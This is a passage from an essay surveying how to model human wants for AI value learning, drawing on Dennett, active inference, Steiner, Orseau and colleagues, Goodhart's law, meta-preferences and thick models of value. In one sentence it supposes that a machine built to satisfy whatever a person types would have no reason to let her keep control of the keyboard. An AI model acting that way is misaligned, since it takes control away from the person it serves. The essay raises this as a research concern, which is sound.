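with T in seconds and k a constant that sets the units. When the time to collision falls from two seconds to one, the energy rises by a factor of about 5.6. Electrons do not repel each other according to where they are going to be in two seconds.

Karamouzas and colleagues warn that their law may not hold in extremely dense crowds, the same conditions in which Gu and colleagues could leave wants out of their model. It seems that a physical model of a crowd can leave out wants when people have too little room to act on them.

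### What a perfect physicist would miss

Dennett thinks that even if a physicist never needed to refer to wants, she would miss a real pattern in what people do, just as his Martians missed the stockbroker's order. He imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone, ask her husband whether he is bringing his boss to dinner, and tell him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction, but only after calculating details like the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. To the Martian, the human's success looks like magic. Dennett adds that a Martian who enters a contest must already regard its opponent as someone who wants to win.

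In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defines a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. For example, any picture made of 900 black or white dots can be sent dot by dot in 900 bits. If the picture consists of regular black bars with 20 stray dots, we can instead send a short rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. Each exception takes about ten bits, so the message needs little more than 200.

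He then applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three ends up on, and any other cell ends up off. This rule is the whole physics of the grid, and applying it predicts every later state without error. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough pattern of cells could work as a computer, so it could play chess. An observer who recognised the chess program could predict its next move by looking for a good one, while an observer who knew only the rule would have to track trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

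Whether a shorter description exists doesn't depend on who is calculating, so Dennett's definition avoids the objection that short descriptions are merely convenient for creatures with limited powers of calculation. But the definition makes wants real only in a weak sense. Dennett contrasts his position with that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom beliefs are real only if corresponding structures exist in the brain. Dennett thinks the pattern could instead be the combined effect of many small processes, none of which resembles a belief. A defender of the physical view can accept all this and still hold that those processes cause all of a person's behaviour.

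### Predicting that Kasparov will win

A critic of Charlie Steiner, who writes about value learning, makes the related argument that an agent model lets us predict the result of a cleverer person's actions without computing the actions themselves. For example, we can be almost certain that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, will beat a randomly chosen opponent, although we can't predict his moves. To predict the win by simulating the parts of his mind, we would have to work out his moves, so we would need to play as well as he does. We can skip the moves if we assume that he wants to win and is good at chess.

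The critic concedes that Kasparov's past results would support the same prediction, and a list of those results includes neither his wants nor any physics. But the list is less useful when circumstances change. Suppose the organisers announce that the first player to lose all his pieces will win. Kasparov's record under the old rules would be little help, but someone who knows he wants to win would expect him to start giving his pieces away.

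The critic also makes the bolder claim that a model good enough to predict its own invention must attribute wants to at least some people. If we modeled people as somewhat complicated thermostats, the critic argues, we would not predict that one of them would write an essay defending that model.

Steiner's first counterexample is a simulation of every particle in the essayist's body, which would reproduce the essay without using the concept of a want. The critic accepts this, given enough computing power, but doubts that any human could predict the invention of physics that way. Steiner then suggests a less extravagant model, with many psychological parts that reinforce or oppose each other depending on the situation. Together, these parts might play the role that wants play in an agent model. The model could reproduce everything people say about wanting even though no single part represented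 a want.

Language models give this suggestion some support. Companies train them mainly to predict text, and they write fluently about wanting even though nobody designed a component for wanting. Training may have created one, however. Steiner seems right that a model of his kind is possible. The critic's argument still applies to people trying to predict one another, who can use only their own brains.

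### Preferences as predictions

*Active inference*, an approach from neuroscience that treats an agent's goals as predictions, is an attempt to join the physical and agent descriptions of a person. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit explains that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and that inward signals carry mainly the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual input. In his example, someone who predicts that he will be holding a cup of tea and finds that he isn't can remove the error by revising his prediction or by picking up the cup.

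When a person reaches for a cup, their brain assumes that they will end up holding it and infers where their muscles are most likely to be on the way there. Lower levels of the brain fill in the detail. Suppose the brain predicts a contraction of 0.75 for one muscle, but the actual contraction is 0.6. If the muscle were only a sense organ, it would signal the difference and the brain would revise its prediction to 0.6. Because the muscle can also move, it contracts to 0.75 instead.

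A system that did only this would look for predictable surroundings and might never bother to eat. The theory therefore adds *fixed priors*, which are expectations that evidence cannot revise. In a simplified version of the earlier body-temperature example, let s be the temperature that the senses report and μ the brain's estimate of it, and suppose that the brain minimises

F = (s − μ)² + (μ − 37)².

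If s is 36°C, the best estimate is 36.5 and F is 0.5. The man can't reduce F further by changing his belief, but if he puts on a coat and s rises to 37, F falls to zero. We could say that he wanted to be warm, or that F, a quantity in his brain, moved to its minimum.

Kulveit guesses that evolution fixed only a few of these expectations, such as those about temperature and food, and that people learn the rest. Someone who usually wears a jacket in cold weather comes to expect to be wearing one, and this expectation leads him to pick it up on his way out.

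Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asks why a man who predicts a cup in his hand doesn't just look at a photograph of his hand holding one. Kulveit answers that a static picture wouldn't fit the rest of the man's model of the world, but that a better illusion can work. When experimenters hide a person's hand and stroke it in time with a visible rubber one, the person starts to treat the rubber hand as his own. Kulveit also agrees that eyes and muscles must handle errors differently, but says the difference is at the edge of the body, so the machinery deeper in the brain could be the same.

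Kulveit is interested in the theory for two main reasons. First, he would like a "physics of agency", because he thinks it would give researchers a better chance of making AI systems safe than rules of thumb would. Second, the theory predicts that people will be prone to wishful thinking, since the same machinery handles what they expect and what they hope for. In the example above, the estimate of 36.5 is higher than the temperature sensed. Someone hoping to meet a friend may briefly see her face on a stranger. Kulveit suspects that this accounts for many of the biases that psychologists list separately.

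One objection to active inference is that it can fit any behaviour. If the smoker takes the cigarette, a theorist can give her a fixed prior that she will be smoking, and if she refuses it, a fixed prior that she will be healthy. A utility function chosen afterwards has the same defect. Kulveit's account of evolution partly answers the objection. He says that DNA has room to specify that an animal should seek food but not which career a person should take, so theorists can't add a fixed prior whenever they need one. But he explains most differences between people by what each has learned, so theorists can still adjust many assumptions about learning to fit the behaviour. Wishful thinking is also a weaker test of the theory than it seems, because people sometimes mistake strangers for someone they dread meeting, and a theorist could probably find a learned expectation to explain that too.

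Kulveit says that neuroscientists mostly accept the account of perception but disagree about extending it to action, and he is himself unsure about attempts to extend it to all living things. He compares the mathematics to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists didn't yet know which formulations were equivalent. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) lists active inference as one of several competing theories and treats prediction in the brain as a by-product of control.

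### A body with no fixed edge

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* also argues that the parts of the brain that predict are not functionally separate from those that move muscles, store memories and process sensations. Agent models usually assume a cleaner division. The designer of a chess program specifies which moves it can make, and everything else belongs to the world. People have no such output channel. They are *embedded* in the world, meaning they are physically part of it and it can change them, including the parts they use to make choices.

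To apply an agent model to someone, we therefore have to decide which events count as her choices. A woman in the Pamplona crowd moves in a loop every 18 seconds, but this doesn't show that she wants to go in circles. Circuits in her spinal cord and brainstem also keep her upright without her deciding anything. But she did choose to enter the square, and she may be choosing to stay.

We also have to decide what counts as part of the smoker. Her craving is one of her wants if the nicotine in her blood is part of her, but interference with what she wants if the nicotine is part of her surroundings. The chemistry is the same either way, so it can't settle the choice. Three glasses of wine may also change how she ranks smoking and abstaining. A single-optimiser model needs one utility function, and physics does not determine whether it should be the one she has when sober.

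People usually handle such questions with common sense. If a colleague's messages turn into random letters, we guess that a cat is walking on her keyboard and don't treat the letters as evidence of what she wants. Some AI researchers expect machines to learn this common sense because it helps with prediction. Others reply that a machine whose goal is to satisfy whatever someone types has no reason to ignore the cat, or to let her keep control of the keyboard. More accurate physics would not help, because a perfect simulation of the room would predict every letter on the screen but wouldn't distinguish the ones she meant from the ones the cat typed.

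## The view that no single model of a person is privileged

We need a model of a woman that includes wants to tell the letters she meant to type from the ones her cat typed, and physics doesn't determine which model to use. Charlie Steiner thinks nothing else does either. In his view, saying that a person wants something means only that a model in which she wants it helps us predict her or talk about her. Many such models work, they conflict in places, and none is the true one. But some work much better than others, so Steiner needs a way to choose between them.

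### What a thermostat wants

Steiner's main argument starts with a thermostat that has one temperature sensor, one dial and one output. It turns on the furnace when the sensor reads below the dial's setting. We can predict its behavior by saying that it wants the whole house to be at 20°C. If somebody blocks the upstairs vents, an agent that cared about the whole house would try to unblock them, but the thermostat carries on as if it wanted only the downstairs to be at 20°C.

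We can cover both situations by saying that the thermostat wants the air around its sensor to be at 20°C. But if somebody replaces the sensor with a battery, that model fails too. Eventually we have to say that the thermostat wants to raise its output signal whenever the input voltage is below the voltage set by the dial. This description is correct in almost any house, but it describes a circuit, and the word "wants" adds nothing to it.

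Each change lets the model cover more environments and makes it more mechanical. At no point do we discover what the thermostat had really wanted. Steiner says the same about himself:

| Environment | What predicts his behaviour |
|---|---|
| The one his ancestors lived in | He wants fresh fruit and vegetables |
| One that also contains Doritos | He wants things that taste good |
| One in which somebody pumps heroin into his brain | Anatomy and chemistry |

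The fruit model failed because Doritos took him outside its *domain of validity*, the range of situations in which we can trust a model of a person. The failure doesn't mean he had secretly wanted Doritos all along. Heroin likewise takes him outside the domain of the model based on taste. Steiner concludes that a programmer can't simply tell a computer to assume that people are agents and work out their values, because there is no single answer to what those values are.

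The argument seems weaker for people than for thermostats. "He wants things that taste good" covers more environments than "he wants fruit", but it still describes a want. Sometimes the want stays the same when the environment changes, as Kasparov's wish to win would if the rules of chess changed. Models that cover more environments become mechanical mainly when the change affects the person's internal machinery, as heroin does.

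One commenter told Steiner that nobody expects an agent model to predict a person perfectly, and that his reasons mostly show that the best model would be hard to find. Steiner answered that he was disputing the assumption that people have a utility function against which we could judge a machine's performance. Another commenter objected that people, unlike thermostats, can look inward and report what they want. Steiner replied that introspection is good at producing talk but much worse at ranking states of the universe. That is fair, but what the smoker says about wanting to stop still rules out some models of her.

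### Agent or device

Steiner relies on judgement to decide when a description has become too mechanical to be about wants. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replace that judgement with a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs, and an *agent* by a goal, from which an observer works out the best actions. The observer starts by giving the two hypotheses equal probability and then applies Bayes's rule:

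P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

A stone is better described as a device than as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" takes one line, while describing it as a device takes an enormous list of numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally short.

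We can make the comparison by counting bits. Each extra bit in a description halves its initial probability, and each bit needed to encode the person's actions, given that description, halves it again. Suppose an agent model of someone takes 20 bits to state and, because its predictions are imperfect, another 0.2 bits per action. A model that gave each of her actual actions a probability of 87 per cent would need about that much. An exact mechanism takes 100 bits to state but predicts every action with certainty, so it needs no more. After n actions the agent model's total is 20 + 0.2n bits, which is less than 100 until n reaches 400.

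Now add a list of her habits that takes 60 bits to state and costs 0.05 bits per action:

| Actions seen | Agent model | Habits | Exact mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 65 | 100 |
| 400 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 220 | 110 | 100 |

The list of habits is the most economical of the three descriptions when the observer has seen between about 267 and 800 actions. The best level of description therefore depends on how much the observer has seen, as well as on the person.

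But an exact mechanism for a human being would take far more than 100 bits to describe. If it took a trillion, the agent model would remain the better choice for about five trillion actions, while an 80-year life lasts only 2.5 billion seconds. An observer who could only watch the person's actions would therefore never have reason to switch to the exact mechanism. People differ from thermostats in this way too, since a thermostat's mechanism is short. But this comparison doesn't determine which of the many possible agent models the observer should use.

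Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis was that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with occasional errors. The device hypothesis was that it reacted only to what was in front of it and to its own last move.

| Path | Better description | Odds in favour |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
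| Straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The slow path still counts as an agent's because that balloon was hard to reach. The random path fits neither hypothesis well, so its odds show only which hypothesis fits less badly. In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. A simple turning rule described this behavior much better than any of the four goals did. Orseau and colleagues say that one might be tempted to think the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but that was not one of the four goals, so the calculation did not test it.

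The answer also depends on the observer's starting assumptions. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute, but notice that almost everything might then look like an agent, because the penalty would not count their agents' planning. They suggest doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's goals. That may be sensible, but it is an adjustment made to get reasonable answers, and another observer might choose a different one.

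### Tests that everything passes

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes testing whether a system's physical behaviour is consistent with having beliefs and goals and acting rationally on them, rather than comparing how well different descriptions predict that behaviour. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of its situation.

Consistency is a weak requirement. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) interprets a system as having a picture of its environment and trying to bring about some event at least once. The interpretation is allowed if the system's behaviour would make that event as likely as possible if the environment matched that picture. The paper proves that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if the event would happen whatever the system did, then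 everything the system does is optimal.

A more demanding test is whether some interpretation makes the system's behaviour the only optimal behaviour. McGregor and colleagues show that this is possible for exactly those systems that never behave randomly. This is because, as with Kosoy's pair who both tossed coins, some definite choice always does at least as well as a random one. The exception is a system with limited memory, for which acting at random can be uniquely best. If chance really decided whether the smoker accepted a cigarette, and her memory had no such limit, no combination of beliefs and goals would make her behaviour the only optimal one.

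Observers can attribute different beliefs to a person and still predict the same behaviour. Suppose a castaway throws bottles with messages into the sea, hoping that at least one will reach somebody, and never learns whether any did. Another bottle matters only if the rest have failed, so she does best to act as if they have. One observer may say she believes they have all failed. Another can redescribe the environment so that her beliefs follow ordinary Bayesian updating, and predict the same throws. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats this as the normal case, because describing something as an agent is optional and there are generally many ways to do it.

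### Different fields, different compressions

Hallgren extends the idea of a cheaper description to whole sciences. On this account, crediting something with memory, goals or an understanding of other minds is a way of compressing its behaviour, and each field keeps only the features that its predictions need. Hallgren compares six fields, including these four:

| Field | What it tries to predict | How it compresses |
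|---|---|---|
| Behavioural economics | Choices in strategic situations | People use rules of thumb and reason a few steps ahead |
| Evolutionary biology | Which traits spread and last | Replicators or learners under selection |
| Control theory | Whether a system stays stable and reaches its target | Feedback loops |
| Cognitive science | How thought and behaviour work | The mind processes information |

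All six fields need some notion of a goal, but they agree on little else. Cognitive scientists treat several kinds of memory as essential. Control theorists need only a minimal record of the system's state, and economists need memory mainly when people play the same game repeatedly. Biologists can model bacteria sharing antibiotic resistance, which may look strategic, by assuming only that a type spreads in proportion to its advantage over the average. Hallgren concludes that scientists choose models of agency for particular purposes and do not discover agency as a property of things.

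Hallgren calls the full comparison illustrative. It synthesises reviews of each field's literature and does not measure how well the models predict. The conclusion also goes further than the evidence. Hallgren likens choosing a model to a physicist's choice between kinetic theory, which describes molecules, and thermodynamics, which describes quantities such as heat and pressure. But physicists can explain much of thermodynamics by the behaviour of molecules, so two theories can both be useful even if one is more basic. Steiner can accept this, since the most basic model of a person would presumably be a physical one that doesn't include wants.

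### Flint's warning about fixed policies

People who rely on one compression may forget that they are using one. Alex Flint, who also writes about AI safety, thinks this has happened with what he calls the agent model. It divides the world into an agent and an environment, with observations passing from the environment to the agent and actions passing back. The model is broader than the single-optimiser model, because it also covers a robot that has no goal and drives forward until it hits a wall. Flint considers it very powerful and is happy for engineers to design robot vacuum cleaners with it.

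He mainly objects that it assumes a fixed *policy*, the rule that turns observations into actions. A man who puts off his tax return may assume he will be just as ready to do it next month, but each delay strengthens his habit of delaying. Somebody who has done harm may decide that an unchangeable part of him caused it, and spend his energy fighting that part. A machine that inferred fixed values from watching a child would serve the adult that child became badly.

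Flint objects to solving this by letting the policy change, because many standard theorems and methods of machine learning depend on a fixed policy. Flint adds that if a person's values could change arbitrarily at every step, inferring them would become hopeless.

The grid experiments suggest that a formal model of an agent can accommodate moderate changes in its goals. In one experiment, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. Orseau and colleagues scored how well different models fit this path, in natural logarithmic units, where lower is better. The model of an agent with one fixed goal scored 92, and the model of a device scored 64. When they allowed the agent's goal to change, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, the agent model scored 30. But they knew the four possible goals beforehand, whereas nobody can list in advance what a child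 will grow up to care about.

Flint is less convincing when he says that a person who regrets a harmful action could simply choose to act differently. The smoker has already tried that. Her habits can change, but noticing this is not enough to change them.

### Reading wants from many small models

Steiner's essay series *Reducing Goodhart* suggests how a machine could learn what people want without looking for one true set of values. The machine would build many partial models of a person and use the preferences in those that predict well for their size, which Steiner calls *competent* preferences. A model's competence is roughly the number of bits it saves in predicting the person's behavior, minus the number needed to state the model.

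Suppose a man prefers two bananas to one. This preference is competent if it helps predict what he does in many different situations. It would not be competent if his answer depended on the wording of the question or on which arguments he had read first, even if he answered sincerely. No single model has to explain everything. Steiner compares preferences to the ideal gas law, which is useful under ordinary conditions but is not fundamental.

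The models must also be "agent-shaped", meaning roughly that they contain wants and choices. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, Steiner explains that prediction alone is not enough because values appear only at a middle level, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. With enough data and computing power, a machine scored only on prediction would model people at a lower level, where values don't appear.

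A commenter objected that a machine might express his values perfectly well in biological terms. Steiner answered that the choice of terms affects what happens in new situations. Someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants to keep their organs in a certain state may get the same medical treatment today. If technology improved enough, the first might be happy to become a cyborg, while the second would refuse.

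Competent preferences can conflict, as when someone wants both bacon and a slim figure. They can also belong to models that divide up life differently. When Steiner says he likes dancing, he has in mind a model in which dancing is one of the things that fill his day. When he says he likes the taste of sugar, he has in mind a model of momentary sensations. He finds it obvious that he shouldn't stay at home eating sugar forever, but neither model specifies how much weight to give the other.

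For this he relies on *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about our own preferences, including how we want others to model us. He does not want a machine to use the most detailed model of him available, because the machine might conclude that he wanted whatever he did, or that he wanted to obey the laws of physics. The machine would have to learn these meta-preferences too, from what people say and do.

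Steiner wants the machine to be cautious outside a model's domain of validity. It could find the edge of that domain by checking where similar models start to give different results. Suppose it has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine give a strange new meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth gives it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so a machine that used the average would serve the meal. Averaging would make sense if one of the ten were the true model and we did not know which. Steiner thinks there is no true model, so he would have the machine give more weight to the low scores and not serve the meal.

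This is sensible advice about dinner, but a commenter on *Goodhart*, the last essay in the series, pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, particularly if we want machines to invent new technologies. Caution can't help much then. Steiner also lists unsolved problems, including how to find agent-shaped models of people inside a much larger model of the world, and how to compare preferences that belong to different models. He presents the proposal as a way of thinking about such machines rather than a design for one.

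### Goodhart's law without true values

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that when people optimise a measure in place of what they want, it tends to become a worse guide to what they want. Suppose scores on a 100-question test are a good guide to how much pupils know. If schools then do whatever raises the scores, they will teach the answers to those 100 questions and little else, and the scores will no longer be a good guide to how much pupils know.

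People who apply the law to value learning usually compare the values a machine has learned with a person's true values. Even if the two are close in everyday life, a powerful machine may find an unusual situation that scores extremely well on the learned values and badly on the true ones. Steiner calls this the absolute version of the law. It makes the problem look hopeless because nobody has the true values to check against.

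His relative version replaces the learned measure with one model of a person's values, and the true values with the other reasonable models, especially those the person finds obvious when she thinks aloud. In this version, Goodhart's law is that optimising for one model tends to make it diverge from the others. A machine that maximised sugar because it followed the model of momentary sensations would do very badly on the model of how Steiner spends his days. We can see this by comparing the two models, without a hidden standard.

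The relative version cannot detect a mistake that all the models share. Suppose every model of the smoker left out her hope of seeing her grandchildren grow up. The models might agree closely and still lead her assistant to do the wrong thing. Steiner can answer that a further model would include this hope, but somebody has to think of building that model. He acknowledges a related difficulty with machines that produce results people are not competent to judge. People may have no competent preference against the results and still feel that something has gone wrong. He would treat that feeling as a meta-preference about how the machine reached the results.

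### Whether the rule for choosing is privileged

Steiner's proposal includes a rule for choosing among models. A critic can object that Steiner must then accept whatever wants the rule produces as what the person really wants, which would make the rule itself a privileged model. Steiner considers a version of this objection in an invented dialogue. The objection is that when he calls an outcome bad, he must be using some model of his own wants, so a machine could find that model and read his real wants from it.

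He replies that he uses several models of himself, all vague and fallible, so the machine still wouldn't find a unique answer. If he eventually had to program in one answer, calling it what he had really wanted would not have helped him choose it. In *Goodhart* he also accepts that his proposal is self-referential, since it uses people's preferences to decide how to find those preferences. The process has to start somewhere, and even the decision to learn human values rather than evolution's is a preference about what to model.

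These replies answer the charge of inconsistency. Choosing a starting point for value learning is like a country choosing which side of the road to drive on, in that the choice has to be made but doesn't reveal an option that was correct all along. The two choices differ because either side of the road works as long as everyone agrees, whereas different starting points might lead one machine to bring the smoker cigarettes and another to hide them.

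More evidence would not necessarily remove the difference. With a suitable starting assumption, Orseau and colleagues' observer soon learns to predict well, so observers who begin with different opinions should come to make similar predictions. But they cannot separate her wants from her biases by behaviour alone, so they may still disagree about what she wants. Steiner may be right that the facts do not single out one model, but whoever builds the machine will have to choose one.

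### Preferences about preferences about preferences

Another problem with using meta-preferences to settle conflicts is that they can conflict too. Steiner's *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* gives the example of a smoker who wants to quit. Her wanting to quit might mean that she would take a pill that stopped her smoking, that she feels and talks in certain ways about quitting, or that she would change an AI's code so that it didn't count smoking among her real preferences. Steiner says these share a pattern but no essence. She might take the pill and still object to a machine that ignored what she wanted now. Settling that conflict would require a preference about her meta-preferences, and so on without end.

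Steiner's preferred solution is to treat each higher level as a correction to the ones below and hope that the corrections quickly become small. Suppose the smoker's behaviour suggests that smoking is worth 4 to her. Her wish to quit subtracts 6, her feeling that she is too hard on herself adds 2, and each later correction is a third as large as the one before, with the opposite sign. The total settles at −0.5, so the machine infers that on balance she would rather not smoke. If the corrections were −6, 6, −6 and so on, the total would alternate between 4 and −2 forever.

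Nobody has shown which pattern real people follow. One commenter doubted that most people have preferences beyond the second level, and thought mood and social pressure settle their deeper conflicts. In that case the regress would stop, but the reason it stopped would give its last step no authority.

Acting on meta-preferences can also change them. Steiner compares a person who keeps revising herself to water running downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, meaning she stays recognisably herself but becomes a little more consistent, or it may run on to an ocean, meaning she ends up the same as people who started out very different from her. He would like a machine to aim for the nearby outcome, but he admits that people sometimes change in sudden jumps, which makes it hard to say what counts as nearby.

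In his comments on Armstrong's agenda, Steiner writes that if he didn't trust an AI, further steps of meta-reasoning would make him trust it even less, because people often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. He hopes that a machine with a good explicit model of people would know which of those statements to discount. But people also have meta-preferences about which statements to discount, so he has not shown that such a model would end the regress.

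## The view that people act on norms, reasons and approval

Suppose the smoker has promised her sister that she will quit. At the party she refuses a cigarette, and when her friend asks why, she says that she promised. A defender of any of the three frames could extend it to cover her refusal, but several philosophers and AI researchers think the extended frame would still leave out the reason she gave. None of the three frames contains reasons, and on this view, adding more wants, players or forces to a model won't supply them.

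### Sen on commitment

The economist Amartya Sen made an influential version of this complaint in *Rational Fools* (1977). He distinguished two motives for helping other people. If you protest against torture because knowing about it makes you feel ill, you act from *sympathy*. If knowing about it makes you no worse off, but you protest because you think torture is wrong, you act from *commitment*.

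Sympathy fits easily into a utility function, much as Fehr and Schmidt's guilt weight does. Commitment is harder to fit, because a committed person may choose an option that she expects to leave her worse off than another would. The smoker might enjoy the evening more with a cigarette, even after allowing for any guilt, and still refuse it. Sen criticized the use of one ranking to describe what someone chooses, what is good for her and what she thinks she should do.

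Sen suggested giving a person several rankings and a ranking of those rankings. The smoker might have one based on her own comfort, another that also counts how her sister's worry makes her feel, and a third that takes account of the promise. She may think it best to act on the third even on evenings when she acts on the first. This is a definite mathematical structure, but we would have to ask her about it because her choices don't reveal it.

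### Frankfurt on wanting to want

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines a *second-order desire* as a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. He compares two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Both may take the drug every day, so a record of what they do would not distinguish them. Frankfurt thinks that caring which desire moves you to act is essential to being a person.

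Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better, but doesn't want to take the drug. A machine that learned only that he wanted to want the drug might mistakenly get him some.

Steiner's meta-preferences include second-order desires, and the regress that troubles him is also a problem for Frankfurt. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire gains no special authority from being about another desire. The smoker's wish to be rid of her craving might be mere vanity. Watson thought that her judgments about what was worth doing mattered instead, which makes his account one of reasons rather than layers of desires.

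### Chang on options that are on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that we can't place all our options on one scale, even when we can compare them. Suppose a student can't rank a career in law against one in philosophy. Gustafsson would call her preferences incomplete, but Chang thinks the two careers are still comparable.

Chang's argument starts from a third career, as a hopeless philosopher, which is clearly worse than the career in law. We then improve it a little at a time until it matches the philosophical career the student is considering. If no small improvement can make two comparable options incomparable, law must be comparable with that career too. She concludes that the two are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. An opponent can reply that the argument resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing any single grain seems to make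 no difference but removing them all does.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has formalised parity using all the rankings that a person could reasonably hold. Two options are on a par if some of these rankings put the first higher and others put the second higher. This looks much like the set of utility functions that represented Sartre's young man, so the mathematics is consistent with both Chang's view and the view that there is a gap. Chang adds that someone facing options on a par can commit to one and so give herself a new reason to pursue it. An observer who saw the student choose philosophy would then be wrong to infer that she had ranked it higher all along.

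### Standards that belong to a role

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues brought several of these ideas into AI research in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which criticises what they call the preferentist approach. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* summarises this approach as assuming that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality consists in satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that training AI systems on preference data is a sound way to make them safe.

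Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A good pharmacist doesn't need a complete theory of what each customer wants, because she can follow the standards of her job on when to hand over the medicine and when to ask a question. The smoker's household assistant could likewise follow a standard such as "buy what she asks for, but don't order more unprompted". It would still need some model of her, and the one Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind would include how she weighs her values against each other with limited time and attention. Their paper proposes a research programme and doesn't test such a model. It also leaves others to negotiate some hard questions, such as whether the smoker's sister should have a say in what the assistant buys.

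*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examines 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to find out how common preferentism is. Of these, 79 per cent never define values, 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent use some form of utility maximisation. The sample probably overstates the pattern, because the researchers drew it from papers citing four influential ones, most of which are about training machines on people's preferences. They also report that only 3 per cent of the papers had a "thick" conception of values, one that places them in a social context. But two annotators reading the same paper agreed about this only 52.8 per cent of the time, so that figure is unreliable.

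The paper calls for replacing utility maximisation with a theory of value that draws on anthropology and social philosophy. It cites the anthropologist David Graeber, who suggested that value is the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in some form that their society recognises. A model of the smoker along these lines would include what a promise between sisters means where she lives. But the paper contains no formal model of a person, and it is hard to see how anyone could use its ideas to predict whether she will smoke.

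### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) objects that a preference ordering records what someone chooses but not why. Someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same ordering whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists have tried to fix this by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. According to Edelman and colleagues, the theory of preferences doesn't specify which conditions to exclude, so economists have to rely on a judgement from outside the theory. The bias terms in the single-optimiser model also require a judgement from outside the model.

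People who hold this view don't think we can simply write our values down in plain language. Suppose a company tells its chatbot to "be helpful", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction doesn't settle whether giving the answers would help her.

Edelman and colleagues therefore propose *thick models of value*, which restrict what can count as a value or a norm. Philosophers call words such as "cruel" and "brave" thick because they describe and judge at the same time. Edelman and colleagues compare their restrictions to a grammar, which limits the form of sentences but leaves people free to say what they like. They describe four kinds:

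- A value must be about the right sort of thing. On one account it must be part of living well, which rules out getting rich as a means to something else.
- A norm must have a suitable connection with what people do, for example because a community accepts it in practice. A fashion that everyone happens to follow doesn't qualify.
- A value must hold up across different people and situations, as honesty tends to.
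- A new value must improve on an old one, for example by correcting an omission. Someone torn between honesty and tact may find that respect for the other person explains when each should come first.

Two lines of work have made parts of this view usable. In the first, Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model interview people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. They define a value as something a person pays attention to when making a choice, and not merely as a means to an end. Some participants first wanted the chatbot to tell her not to have an abortion because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they paid attention to whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in a given situation would become wiser, and the researchers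 combined these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair. This suggests that people accept the procedure, but it doesn't show that the values it identifies predict what they will do.

The second line of work adds norms to game theory. An artificial agent assumes that the others have desires of their own and may also share some norms. It then looks for collective behaviour that their desires don't explain. Suppose that a visitor sees five people walk around a lawn, although crossing it would be quicker. She thinks that each would go around with probability 0.2 if there were no norm, and 0.9 if there were one. If she began by giving a norm only a 10 per cent chance, the odds in its favour are now

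(0.1/0.9) × (0.9/0.2)⁵ ≈ 205 to 1.

This calculation depends on her knowing what the walkers want. If the grass is wet and they all dislike muddy shoes, each might have walked around it anyway, and she has learned nothing about norms. In a table comparing the approaches, Edelman and colleagues describe their own as "still mostly theoretical".

### Inferring one value from another

One kind of reason, valuing one thing because of other things one values, already has a formula. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, writes that he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is highly confident that the man doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He inferred this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health, without having seen him avoid scorpions.

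De Font-Reaulx argues that much of what we value has this structure. We value one thing because we expect it to help bring about another, so an observer can infer values from values as well as from behaviour. He proposes that the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

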